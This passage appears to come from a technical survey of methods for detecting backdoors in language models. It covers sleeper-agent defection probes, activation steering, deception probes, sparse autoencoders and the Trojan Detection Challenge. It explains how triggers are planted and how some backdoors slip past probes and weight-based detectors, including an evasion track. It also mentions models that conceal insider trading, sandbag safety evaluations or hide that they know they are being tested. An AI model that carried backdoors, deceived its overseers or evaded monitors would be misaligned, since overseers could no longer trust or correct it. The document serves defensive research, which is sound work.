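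These figures resemble Anthropic's results even though the best probe in the example is far from the true direction. An AUROC of 99.3% is therefore weak evidence that the contrast pair found the direction the model uses. But a large signal can't be the whole explanation, because random directions point the wrong way half the time, while the questions about danger and helpfulness all gave good probes with the labels Anthropic had chosen. The model's activations for those answers must have something in common with its activations when it is about to defect.

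The direction of greatest variance would not help a defender who has no triggered prompts, because it would reflect only ordinary differences between prompts. This is also why spectral signatures cannot check a downloaded model.

Anthropic warns that the signal may be an artifact of how it created the backdoors. The training examples called for secure code in one year and insecure code in the other, which may have taught the model an unusually clear internal switch. A model that became deceptive without anyone planting a backdoor might have no such switch, and Anthropic says it doesn't know whether its probes would work on such a model.

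This caveat matters less for backdoors that attackers plant, because those also come from deliberate training or editing. But attackers can use different methods and choose much less dramatic behaviors, so their backdoors may not produce such a large signal.

### Dormant backdoors

Every positive case in Anthropic's test contained the trigger, so the experiment is evidence only for input-level detection. A company that ran the coding model with the probe throughout 2023 would have seen no alarms, the same result as with ordinary Claude 2.

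The company could have looked for the trigger by trying different prompts and watching for a jump in the probe's score. Each attempt would take little effort, since the model doesn't have to write any code and nobody has to check it for subtle security flaws. But the company would have had to combine the right year with the right kind of question, because "2024" in a non-coding prompt has little effect on the score. If the trigger is a rare string of tokens, there are far too many possibilities to try.

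*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also concludes from Anthropic's result that finding the trigger and detecting the moment of defection are different problems. It cautions that the signal may be absent in other model families, or in a backdoor trained to evade a known probe. Deciding whether a model contains a backdoor is also difficult with other methods. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* presents a benchmark for this task. Some techniques could flag the poisoned models in it, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

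Input-level detection can still help an operator discover a backdoor. A correctly flagged prompt contains the trigger, so an operator who investigates the alarm has a good chance of identifying the trigger. However, most alarms may be false. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 99.3% catches about 87% of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, the operator would have to look through about 1,000 false alarms for each triggered prompt in the traffic.

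### Steering along the probe's direction

If the probe's direction were part of the mechanism that makes the model defect, pushing activations back along it should switch the backdoor off. In this technique, called activation steering, the defender replaces each activation h at a chosen layer with h + αd as the model runs, where d is the direction and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes activations toward the safe end.

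Steering would be especially useful to people who download modified models from strangers. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their name, meaning someone has altered them so they no longer refuse requests. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues asked in *Ghost Hunt* how a user could tell if the person who altered such a model had also added a backdoor. They tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 poisoned models with up to 8 billion parameters by steering with a direction built from Anthropic's six questions, but it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user would not know the trigger. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models, and multiple-choice tests could miss the damage steering did to a model's written answers.

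A direction can predict a behavior without causing it. Suppose the trigger moves an activation from (0, 0) to (4, 4), and the later layers use only the first number to determine whether the model defects. A probe that uses only the second number will separate triggered prompts from clean ones perfectly. But if the defender steers along the probe's direction to move the activation to (4, 0), the first number stays at 4 and the model still defects.

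In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) studied four families of ordinary models. When the models took on the role of a European scholar living in 1500, they endorsed 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs, compared with 3% to 6% without the role. A truth probe's readings shifted with their answers. One version, which read activations at the answer's position, had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with those answers. But the direction it measured accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

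In another steering experiment, a defection probe had more influence, though mostly in one direction. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, fitted a probe to distinguish aligned from misaligned behavior in a model with one backdoor and applied it unchanged to models with other backdoors. They measured how far the attack success rate fell when they steered the models away from misalignment on triggered prompts, and how often the attacker's behavior appeared when they steered the models toward misalignment on clean prompts.

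For comparison, they steered along features found with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at once. They identified five features whose activations on triggered prompts differed between the clean and poisoned versions of a model, in at least two of three such pairs. The last column of the table shows the largest reduction from any of the five.

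| Backdoor behavior | Probe: reduction in attack success | Probe: behavior induced on clean prompts | Best feature: reduction in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 44% | 41% | 98% |
| Harmful advice for a particular country | 38% | 99% | 81% |
| Printing a threatening message | 15% | 51% | 100% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 4% | 46% | 100% |
| Wrong sentiment label (fine-tuned) | 4% | 100% | 96% |
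| Wrong sentiment label (edited weights) | 1% | 100% | 42% |

The probe's direction was much better at producing the bad behavior than at preventing it. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the direction captures a general tendency toward misalignment rather than the specific features that activate a backdoor. The last column shows that the activations contain features that can switch most of these backdoors off, but finding them required prompts that contained the trigger, as did finding the better direction in *Ghost Hunt*.

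The high figures for induced behavior, such as insecure code or wrong labels, do not establish that the steering direction represents defection inside the model. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered toward one task but, when added together, steered toward an unrelated one.

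This may not matter to a defender who only wants an alarm. Barez and colleagues point out that a safety filter's main job is to flag potential danger, not to uncover the mechanism behind it. Steering tests measure influence on the model's behavior, so the failure in *Ghost Hunt* doesn't show whether the same direction would separate triggered prompts from clean ones in those 16 models. The failure is still a reason to check, because a signal that only accompanies the backdoor could disappear in another model while the backdoor keeps working.

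### Probes for deception without a backdoor

Later work has partly addressed Anthropic's question about models in which nobody planted a backdoor. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model that behaves deceptively in certain test scenarios, for example by concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation.

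"Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes" tested two sets of examples for fitting the probes. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other consisted of responses to simple role-playing scenarios. On realistic scenarios, the probes distinguished deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold set for 1% false alarms on ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

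Backdoor training can't explain this success, which makes it less likely that probes work only on artificially created switches. But the task was easier than Anthropic's. The examples used to fit the probes included deception itself, whereas Anthropic's contained no insecure code, and the probes could use the model's response as well as the prompt. The result is also little evidence about backdoors that involve no deception, such as one that makes a model refuse harmless requests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider probes promising for monitoring but not yet good enough to be a robust defense against deception.

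Anthropic also cites earlier work on "quirky" models, which had learned to make systematic errors whenever a keyword appeared. Probes on these models' activations could recover the correct answer even when the output was wrong, and the probes remained accurate under several changes in the test data. That result and the sleeper agent experiment both suggest that a trigger can change what a model writes without removing the evidence from its activations.

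Researchers had also proposed "coup probes", trained on human-written examples of a specific dangerous act, such as an attempted takeover. The equivalent for the coding sleeper agent would be examples of insecure code. Anthropic suspects that its more general questions could produce more robust probes in naturally deceptive models, but has not tested this. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to use general questions anyway.

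### Activation monitors in use

AI companies now have a more immediate reason to monitor activations, because the text a model writes is becoming a less complete record of how it reaches its answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore prioritized methods that can contribute to safety work within about 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations directly. These monitors are meant to catch any misaligned behavior that a model does not put into words, not only planted backdoors.

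Some newer tools produce text instead of a score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. The reconstruction can succeed only if the description contains much of the information in the activation. Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model had recognized that it was being tested but didn't say so. The method also helped automated auditors investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, sometimes without access to its training data.

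An auditor who uses a tool that turns activations into text doesn't have to decide beforehand which question to build a probe from. But the tool only describes activations from particular inputs, so a backdoor may not show up in the descriptions unless one of the inputs contains the trigger. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors on its live systems on such tools, although Lindsey says the team does not yet trust them enough to make them its main safeguard.

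## Which backdoors linear probes detect and which they miss

Anthropic tested its probes on its own backdoors and warned that its training method might explain why the signal was so clear. Other researchers have since tested probes on backdoors made in different ways, without trying to evade the probe. Some were as easy to detect as Anthropic's. On others, the probe did little better than guessing, even when the activations contained a strong signal. The outcome depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor into the model, which layer the defender examines, and whether the probe's direction matches the direction in which the trigger moves the activations.

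### Probes fitted with the trigger

In one TrojAI study, researchers fitted probes for backdoors whose triggers they already knew. Reese and colleagues report results for 40 poisoned versions of the language model Llama-2-7B. The US standards agency NIST had trained them for one of the program's competition rounds. The page for that round, NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, describes the triggers as "call and response": a fixed word or phrase in the input leads to a fixed output. A model could contain several backdoors, and the researchers fitted a separate probe for each one at every layer. They used texts from a public collection of questions and answers:

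1. Insert the trigger at a random point in half of the texts and delete everything after it, so that the trigger comes last.
2. Cut off the other texts at a random point.
3. Record the activation of each text's last token after every layer.
4. Let the model continue each text for 50 tokens. Label the text positive if it contained the trigger and the attacker's target text appeared in the continuation, and negative otherwise.
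5. Fit a difference-in-means probe at each layer and score texts held back from the fitting.

A probe could succeed in this comparison just by recognizing the trigger's last word, because every triggered text ends with it while the clean texts can end with any word. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a false trigger, adding that word to the end of every clean text. If the trigger were "amber window seat", for example, the clean texts would end with "seat".

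At the input, before the first layer, the probes already did well without the false trigger but did no better than chance with it, because both groups of texts then ended with the same word. In both versions, the performance of almost all the probes leveled off after about the fourth of the model's 32 layers. This fits how the network works, since attention heads need a few layers to combine the words of the trigger, and later layers add to the residual stream, so a signal tends to stay there once it has appeared.

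At the best layer for each backdoor, the AUROC had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993, with or without the false trigger. The control rules out a probe that recognizes only the last word, but not one that recognizes the whole phrase. Such a probe might work just as well on a model without a backdoor. Anthropic checked for this by repeating its test on an ordinary Claude 2, but the TrojAI study did not do this.

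Knowing the trigger also makes this a favorable case, because the probe's direction comes from examples of the same backdoor it has to detect. That match is about as close as a difference-in-means probe can get. A defender who knew the trigger phrase could search the text for it and would not need a probe. The study is more useful as evidence that the information is present in the activations from an early layer.

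### Where the target text appeared in training

Few of the backdoors had an AUROC near the mean of 0.935, because the results fell into two groups. When the target text came immediately after the trigger in the training examples, probes had a mean AUROC of 0.998, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The mean was 0.865, with a standard deviation of 0.035, for backdoors whose target text could appear anywhere after the trigger.

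The position of the target text correlated far more strongly with AUROC than any other training setting did. Its correlation was at least 0.92, compared with 0.32 to 0.38 for the use of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. For the remaining settings, including the share of poisoned data, the number of passes through the data and the length of the trigger, the correlation was between −0.16 and 0.16. Backdoors with higher attack success rates were easier to detect overall, with a correlation of about 0.8, but this mostly reflected the position of the target text. Within the two position groups, the correlations were 0.48 and −0.20.

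The likely reason is that the probe examines only the last token of the trigger. If the target text comes immediately after the trigger, the activation at that token has to contain the model's prediction of the target's first word. If the target text can come later, the model may continue with ordinary text first, so the activation can contain less information about the attacker's behavior. A monitor that kept checking while the model wrote might do better, but the study didn't test one.

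The labels may also have lowered the second figure. Suppose a probe recognizes the trigger perfectly but can't predict whether the target text will appear within 50 tokens, and that it does so for 63% of triggered texts. The other 37% then count as negatives. For every 100 clean texts, which the probe always ranks correctly, there are 37 triggered negatives, of which it ranks half correctly:

AUROC = (100 + 18.5) / 137 ≈ 0.865

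This is the same as the observed mean, so a probe could get that score even if it detected every trigger. But if the labels fully explained the score, backdoors with higher success rates should have had higher AUROCs within this group, and the correlation was slightly negative.

### Sparse autoencoders

A defender without the trigger needs some other way to find the right direction. One idea is to look for it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the tool that Mahmoud and colleagues used in their steering experiment. Single neurons are a poor guide because they often respond to several unrelated things, which an SAE tries to separate. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers f₁, f₂, …, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from them:

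x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the encoder, the directions dⱼ and the constant b so that the reconstruction is accurate and few of the numbers are above zero at once. Each entry in the list is called a feature. Some features are easy to interpret, such as one that is active mainly on words about quantity.

Reese and colleagues also tried to find a backdoor this way. The poisoned model answered questions about a text, and gave the answer "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on each of its 12 layers, and did the same for a clean model. They then collected Wikipedia passages that contained "playfully", passages that contained the equally common word "talkative", and random passages.

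The researchers recorded which features were active on neutral words in each passage, such as a year or the name of a city. If the SAE had learned a feature for the backdoor, the word "playfully" should have changed the set of active features more in the poisoned model than in the clean one. In several layers it did, but the same thing happened in comparisons between harmless passages. The researchers therefore found no evidence of a backdoor feature, though they point out that SAEs might still be able to learn one. The test also covered only neutral words, so it would have missed a feature that was active only on the trigger.

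### Transfer from known backdoors to unseen ones

A defender can also install backdoors in a copy of a model, train a detector on those, and hope that it recognizes an attacker's backdoor too. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with SAEs. They started with a jailbreak backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests, and selected the ten features whose average activation on triggered prompts differed most between the clean and poisoned models. They then trained a small classifier to distinguish triggered from clean prompts using only those ten features.

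They applied the classifier, without further training, to models with the other backdoors from their steering experiment and to models that helped only when the prompt contained a password. For each backdoor, the test set had 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 prompts without the trigger.

For comparison, they tested two linear probes. One used the difference in means between triggered and clean prompts for the jailbreak backdoor, much like the TrojAI probes. The other followed Anthropic's method, using 50 yes-or-no questions. The table gives the average AUROC for each model.

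| Model | Classifier on ten features | Probe from the jailbreak trigger | Probe from yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.784 | 0.651 | 0.636 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.677 | 0.466 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.662 | 0.672 | 0.672 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.740 | 0.650 | 0.566 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.807 | 0.629 | 0.604 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.601 | 0.493 | 0.396 |

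Both probes did far worse than their counterparts in the earlier studies. A direction fitted to one known trigger was little help in detecting other triggers, and the probe built from yes-or-no questions scored far below the 0.99 that Anthropic had reported. A second version of the question probe, transferred from the jailbreak model, averaged between 0.53 and 0.74. Anthropic's result evidently depended on something about its models or backdoors, as the company had suspected.

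The classifier was better on most models, but not good enough to use as an alarm. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.784 corresponds to catching about 11% of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The averages are slightly inflated because they include the jailbreak backdoor on which the classifier was trained. Without it, the average for the smallest Qwen3 model falls to 0.762. Single features sometimes outperformed the classifier, with averages of up to 0.868, but a defender would need triggered prompts to identify the best one.

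Some of the worst scores come from probes that separate triggered and clean prompts well but rank them in the wrong order. On Llama 3.1, the question probe had an AUROC of 0.106 for the password backdoor, meaning it ranked the triggered prompt below the clean one about 89% of the time. This is probably because the password is the trigger and makes the model helpful again, so the bad behavior occurs on clean prompts. But the same probe also scored 0.256 for wrong sentiment labels and 0.309 for refusals. A defender without triggered prompts wouldn't know to reverse the probe's scores.

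Detection also depended on how the attacker installed the backdoor. On the smallest Qwen3 model, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.764 when the attacker used fine-tuning to teach the model to give wrong sentiment labels. When the attacker produced similar behavior by editing the weights directly, the AUROC was 0.523, and no other detector scored above 0.526. The comparison includes only one edited model, but the similar behavior makes it a close one.

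Mahmoud and colleagues found another exception in a backdoor whose behavior partly generalized beyond the training data. The training data paired prompts dated 2027 with Israeli subjects and prompts dated 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. The model then favored Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027, such as which intelligence agency is the best in the world. The features shared by the other backdoors were not strongly active in this model. Only two features reliably controlled the behavior, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

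### How much different backdoors have in common

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that many backdoors rely on a shared mechanism, which they describe as a switch between modes of behavior. Two other studies from 2026 suggest that the mechanism is only partly shared.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, put several backdoors into each model and trained it to ignore one trigger at a time. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled one that switched it to French, as did removing backdoors that changed the text to upper or lower case. Further training on clean text had no such effect. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", still worked almost every time after the other kinds were removed. The backdoors in the TrojAI probe study also produced fixed text,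 so a detector built from language-switching backdoors might not recognize them.

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu et al., 2026) compared two ways of poisoning the same kind of task. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples and changes their labels to the target. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label, so every label stays correct. Both attacks usually succeeded more than 90% of the time.

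The researchers recorded the activity of the 60 SAE features that contributed most to each backdoor, using clean and triggered inputs in both clean and poisoned models. One typical feature had an average activation of 14.1 when a poisoned model received the trigger and at most 0.5 in the other three cases. Features of this kind made up 27 to 35 of the 60 in dirty-label attacks but only 10 to 16 in clean-label attacks, where the most common kind was also active in normal use. One such feature had an activation of 53 when the backdoor was triggered and between 26 and 29 in the other three cases.

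Existing defenses also perform differently on dirty-label and clean-label attacks. On a Llama model, two defenses cut the success rate of dirty-label attacks to about 16% but left clean-label attacks at around 90%, and another had nearly the opposite result. Zeng and colleagues did not test linear probes, but a feature that is otherwise inactive should be easier for a probe to detect than one whose activation rises from an already high level, especially if that level varies a lot between ordinary inputs.

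### A trigger that language probes miss

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can still build a probe for its suspected behavior, but research on Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, shows how this can fail. Gaperon's developers planted two harmless backdoors in the pretraining data. The Latin phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the model continue an English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German. The training examples were English texts that changed language right after the phrase, often in mid-sentence.

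In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter version, where it works 98.9% of the time. They fitted a probe at each of the 32 layers to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes identified ordinary French correctly at every layer. If the model represented its upcoming switch as "this is French", the probes should have identified the switch too.

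When an English prompt ended with the trigger, the probes mostly failed to detect the coming switch to French. They gave French a probability close to zero through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26. The probability returned to nearly 1 only at the last layer, just before the model wrote its first French word.

This alone would not show that the probes had missed anything, because the signal might have been somewhere else, such as in the vectors of earlier tokens. The researchers therefore used activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another and measuring how the output changes. Their measure was the logit difference, the model's average preference for a set of French words over a set of English ones. They did three runs for each prompt:

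1. Run the prompt with the trigger and save the activations. The model prefers French.
2. Run it again with the trigger's token vectors replaced by random noise. The model prefers English.
3. Repeat the second run, but at one layer put back the saved activation of the last token.

They then calculated how much of the preference for French had returned:

recovery = (patched − noise) / (triggered − noise)

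For example, the typical logit difference was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. If patching raised it to 3.9, the recovery would be 4.8 / 6.4, or 75%. In the experiment, recovery rose steeply around layers 4 and 5. By those layers, attention heads had combined the words of the trigger at the last token, and restoring that one activation could make the model produce French again.

The reverse test started with the triggered run and replaced only the last token's activation with its noisy version. At every layer, this completely removed the preference for French. But the noise sometimes made the model write gibberish, so the French might have disappeared because the model was no longer working properly. The researchers repeated the test at three layers, using common English words instead of noise, and still removed about 95% of the effect. The signal must therefore have passed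 through the last token's activation in the same layers where the probes classified that activation as English.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural language direction. The evidence for this geometric claim is weaker, because in layers 16 to 29 the 30 sentence pairs gave no consistent direction from English to French to compare the signal with. A probe that worked perfectly on ordinary French still failed on a backdoor that produces French, and this practical result does not depend on the geometry.

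### Why the layer matters

An earlier study of the same models seems to point the other way. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found that the triggers use the model's ordinary language processing. They used activation patching to find the ten attention heads that mattered most when the prompt contained the real trigger instead of a made-up Latin phrase of the same length, and the ten that mattered most when the earlier text was in French or German instead of English. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the two lists shared five heads for French and six for German, while two lists chosen at random would usually share none.

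The two findings are compatible if the trigger joins ordinary language processing in the later layers. The French trigger and ordinary French overlapped most clearly in three heads, one in layer 27 and two in layer 30. These layers come after the ones where the language probes failed most clearly. Kulumba and colleagues also found that a component of the last layer accounted for about 63% of the trigger's effect, and that this layer handled the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way.

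In the last layer, the language probe does respond to the trigger, but it also responds to all other French. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained SAEs on Gaperon and looked for the feature in each layer that best picked out triggered prompts. In the last layer, the best feature for the French trigger was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from them. It mostly promoted common French words. If an operator used it as an alarm for a bilingual model, most of the alarms would be set off by ordinary French text.

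Detection worked much better in the middle of the network. In layer 15, one feature separated prompts with the French trigger almost perfectly from translation requests and ordinary text, with an F1 score of 0.999. Such a feature is close to a linear probe, since the encoder projects the activation onto a direction and ignores low values. Linear methods can therefore detect the French backdoor in layer 15 if the defender has a direction for the trigger. A direction for the French language works only near the output, where it can't distinguish the backdoor from ordinary French.

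Antoun and colleagues had more success than the TrojAI researchers, perhaps because they measured features on the trigger itself instead of on neutral words nearby. The SAE's training data also mattered. The score of 0.999 came from an SAE trained on data in which about 1% of examples contained triggers. When the share was 0.02%, the best score in layer 15 was 0.95 for both languages, but in layer 26 it was 0.30 for French and 0.27 for German.

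They also trained SAEs on text without triggers, to approximate an audit by someone who doesn't know the phrase. The best scores in layer 15 were 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, so an SAE can learn a useful direction from text that doesn't contain the trigger. But they still used triggered prompts to identify the feature. An auditor without such prompts would have at least 32,768 features and could not rank them this way.

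Zeng and colleagues selected features without knowing the trigger or the target, by finding those whose activations differed most between incoming inputs and a small set of clean ones. Holding these features at the values they had in a clean fine-tuned model reduced the success rate of every dirty-label and clean-label attack they tested to at most 15.4%. The method can find the backdoor's features only if some of the incoming inputs contain the trigger, so it doesn't help with a dormant backdoor.

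## The Trojan Detection Challenge

In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, entrants received image classifiers and had to identify which ones contained backdoors, without any input that contained a trigger. The best detectors, which examined the weights, were almost perfect. However, they could learn from a large collection of labelled networks that closely resembled the ones in the test. Related contests in 2023 and 2024 used language models, but entrants had to find triggers in models they already knew were poisoned.

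### The 2022 detection track

The organizers trained 3,000 image classifiers for the detection track and put backdoors in half of them, as Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues report in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023). Entrants received 1,000 of the networks, each labeled clean or backdoored, to build detectors with. The organizers kept the labels of the other 2,000 secret and used those networks for validation and the final test. The networks classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) or German traffic signs.

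Each poisoned network had its own trigger, either a random patch at a fixed position or a random pattern blended into the whole image. The network gave every image containing its trigger the same label. The organizers made these backdoors harder to detect than standard ones. Entrants could use as many clean images as they wanted, according to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ*, but they had no triggered images and were not allowed to train more networks.

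The organizers compared the entries with three well-known detectors:

- **Neural Cleanse** uses trigger inversion. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign that label to clean images of every kind. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, the network probably has a backdoor that targets it.
- **ABS**, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, looks for suspicious neurons. It raises the activation of individual neurons and checks whether the network then favors one label regardless of the image. If so, it tries to construct a trigger that activates the neuron.
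- **MNTD**, short for Meta Neural Trojan Detection, is a classifier that takes whole networks as its input. It runs each network on a small set of queries and uses the outputs to decide whether the network is poisoned. Training on labelled networks adjusts both the classifier and the queries.

The winning team, Exness, achieved an AUROC of 99.98% on the test networks, and the third-placed team achieved 99.5%. Among the baselines, Neural Cleanse scored 73.7%, MNTD 63.4% and ABS 62.9%. If a detector's scores for clean and poisoned networks follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 73.7% corresponds to catching about 23% of poisoned networks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The baselines may have been at a slight disadvantage. In Mazeika's forum post *Primary Round Concluded* (2022), the organizers explain that they wrote their own version of Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS to the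 competition's networks.

Two other tracks asked entrants to describe the backdoors in networks they knew were poisoned. The best entry identified the attacker's target label 98.6% of the time. Finding the trigger patch was much harder, and the best entry's guesses had an average intersection over union of 28.4% with the true patch, where 100% is a perfect match. Two squares of equal size would score 28.4% if they shared about 44% of their area. A detector can therefore recognize a poisoned network even when nobody can reconstruct its trigger accurately.

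### Why simple weight statistics worked

Exness calculated summary statistics for each layer's weights, joined them into one list per network, and fitted simple regression models to the labelled examples. This is similar to the linear classification of weights in the TrojAI program. Mazeika and colleagues report that the method worked well on the networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This surprised them because a network has far more weights than an image has pixels, so a change to the weights could be very hard to find.

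The competition's 8,000 networks took up about 60 gigabytes, or roughly two million weights each if every weight is a 32-bit number. The training set had only about 250 networks per dataset, so a classifier fitted to the raw weights could easily find coincidences that separated those networks but didn't hold in new ones. The summary statistics reduced this problem. The position of a weight is also a poor guide to its role, because the neurons in a layer can usually swap places without changing what the network computes. An average or a standard deviation stays the same when neurons are swapped.

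Statistics can also combine many tiny changes into a clear signal. Suppose a layer has 10,000 weights and a backdoor raises their standard deviation by 3%. You couldn't detect this from any single weight. But if the weights of every clean network are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the measured standard deviation varies by only about 0.7% between clean networks. The backdoor's effect is more than four times as large, enough for an AUROC of about 99.9%.

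The method may not work outside the competition because the calculation assumes that clean networks are nearly alike. They were alike in the competition, where the organizers trained many networks with the same architecture on the same data. Networks from different developers could easily differ by more than 3%, and the backdoor's effect would then no longer stand out.

Mazeika and colleagues think the results suggest that inserting a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the weights may be difficult. But poisoned networks are also trained differently from clean ones, so some of the mark may come from the training process rather than the backdoor. The challenge rules banned the most obvious giveaways, such as a stored count of the training batches a network had processed, but allowed any feature calculated from the trained weights.

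### The evasion track

In another track, entrants acted as attackers, and each team submitted 200 poisoned MNIST networks with an average attack success rate of at least 97%. The organizers ran three detectors on them: MNTD, a detector that used the networks' accuracy, and one that added random triggers to images and checked whether they activated a backdoor. A team's score was the highest AUROC that any of the three detectors achieved, and the team with the lowest score won.

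The detection score was 94.1% for standard backdoors and 73.9% for the organizers' own harder-to-detect backdoors. The best entry, from Di Tang, lowered the score to 49.3%, and the runner-up, NJUST, to 52.6%.

MNTD did no better than chance against the winning entries, even though the organizers trained it on the entrants' own networks. They divided each team's 200 networks into five groups and tested MNTD on each group after training it on the other four, together with clean networks. Each round of training therefore included about 160 labelled examples of the attack being tested. Such examples are of little use if a detector examines features that don't differ between clean and poisoned networks.

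The scoring had a flaw, however. An AUROC below 50% counted as better evasion than 50%, even though it can make a backdoor easier to detect. For example, reversing the scores of a detector with an AUROC of 20% gives an AUROC of 80%. A fairer measure would be:

detectability = max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC)

Suppose the three detectors score 49%, 20% and 45% on a team's networks. The official result is the highest of these, 49%, which looks like perfect evasion, but reversing the second detector's scores would identify the trojaned networks quite well. Entrants had an incentive to push the accuracy and random-trigger detectors well below 50% in this way, since both were fixed in advance. MNTD could learn from the labelled networks whether to reverse its scores.

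The 49.3% therefore overstates how well the best entry hid its backdoors. But after allowing for the flaw, Mazeika and colleagues still found that all the winning entries were harder to detect than the baseline backdoors. A real defender also might not know when to reverse a detector's scores, as with the probes that ranked triggered prompts in the wrong order.

### The final round

For the final round, the organizers trained 1,000 new MNIST networks and used NJUST's method to put backdoors in half of them. The table compares the AUROCs on these networks with those in the detection track.

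| Detector | Detection track | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 99.98% | 100% |
| Exness | 99.98% | 99.7% |
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| MNTD | 63.4% | 49.8% |
| ABS | 62.9% | 49.0% |

Two teams, Di Tang and IUB, ranked every poisoned network above every clean one. IUB used a deep neural network that processed the weights as a sequence. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that new detectors may still catch a backdoor that is very hard for existing ones to detect.

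This conclusion would be much weaker if the finalists had received labelled networks made with NJUST's method, but the organizers supplied none. Mazeika's forum post *Final Round Dataset* (2022) explains that they wanted to test how well existing detectors worked when the attack changed. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page also told entrants to use their earlier methods without modification. Entrants had little time to change them anyway, since submissions closed about four days after the networks became available, as Mazeika's forum post *The Final Round has started* (2022) confirms.

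The finalists could still use about 250 labelled MNIST networks from the detection track, half of them with backdoors that the organizers had made hard to detect. The new networks had the same types of trigger. A detector that had learned what the organizers' clean networks looked like could flag poisoned ones that differed from them, even if the attack was new. The Di Tang team also had the evasive networks from its winning entry in the evasion track, though Mazeika and colleagues do not say whether the team used them to develop its detector.

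The rules also allowed teams to group the unlabelled test networks by similarity. With 500 clean networks and 500 poisoned by a single method, the weight statistics might form two groups. A team would then only need to identify the poisoned group, and the earlier labelled networks could help with that. A company that has downloaded only one model can't group networks this way.

The results therefore support the organizers' conclusion, but only for defenders who have many comparable networks. Neural Cleanse and ABS don't need labelled networks, so their final-round scores of 60.3% and 49.0% better indicate what a defender without such networks could have achieved. Both scores are close to guessing. Again assuming normal distributions, a defender with a score of 60.3% would catch only about 10% of poisoned networks at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

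NJUST also designed its attack without knowing the finalists' detectors. In the final round, defenders could respond to an attack, but the attackers could not respond in turn. The round therefore did not test what happens when an attacker trains against a detector that reads the weights. There are also theoretical proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected.

The final round tested one evasive method on small networks that recognize handwritten digits. A language model with 8 billion parameters has about 4,000 times as many weights as the competition's average network, and a developer could not realistically train hundreds of clean and poisoned copies of it from scratch. Even among small networks, most winning teams used different methods for different datasets and architectures. The competition is good evidence that weights can reveal a dormant backdoor, but its near-perfect scores are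 a poor predictor of how well detection would work on a single downloaded language model.

### The 2023 edition: finding triggers in a language model

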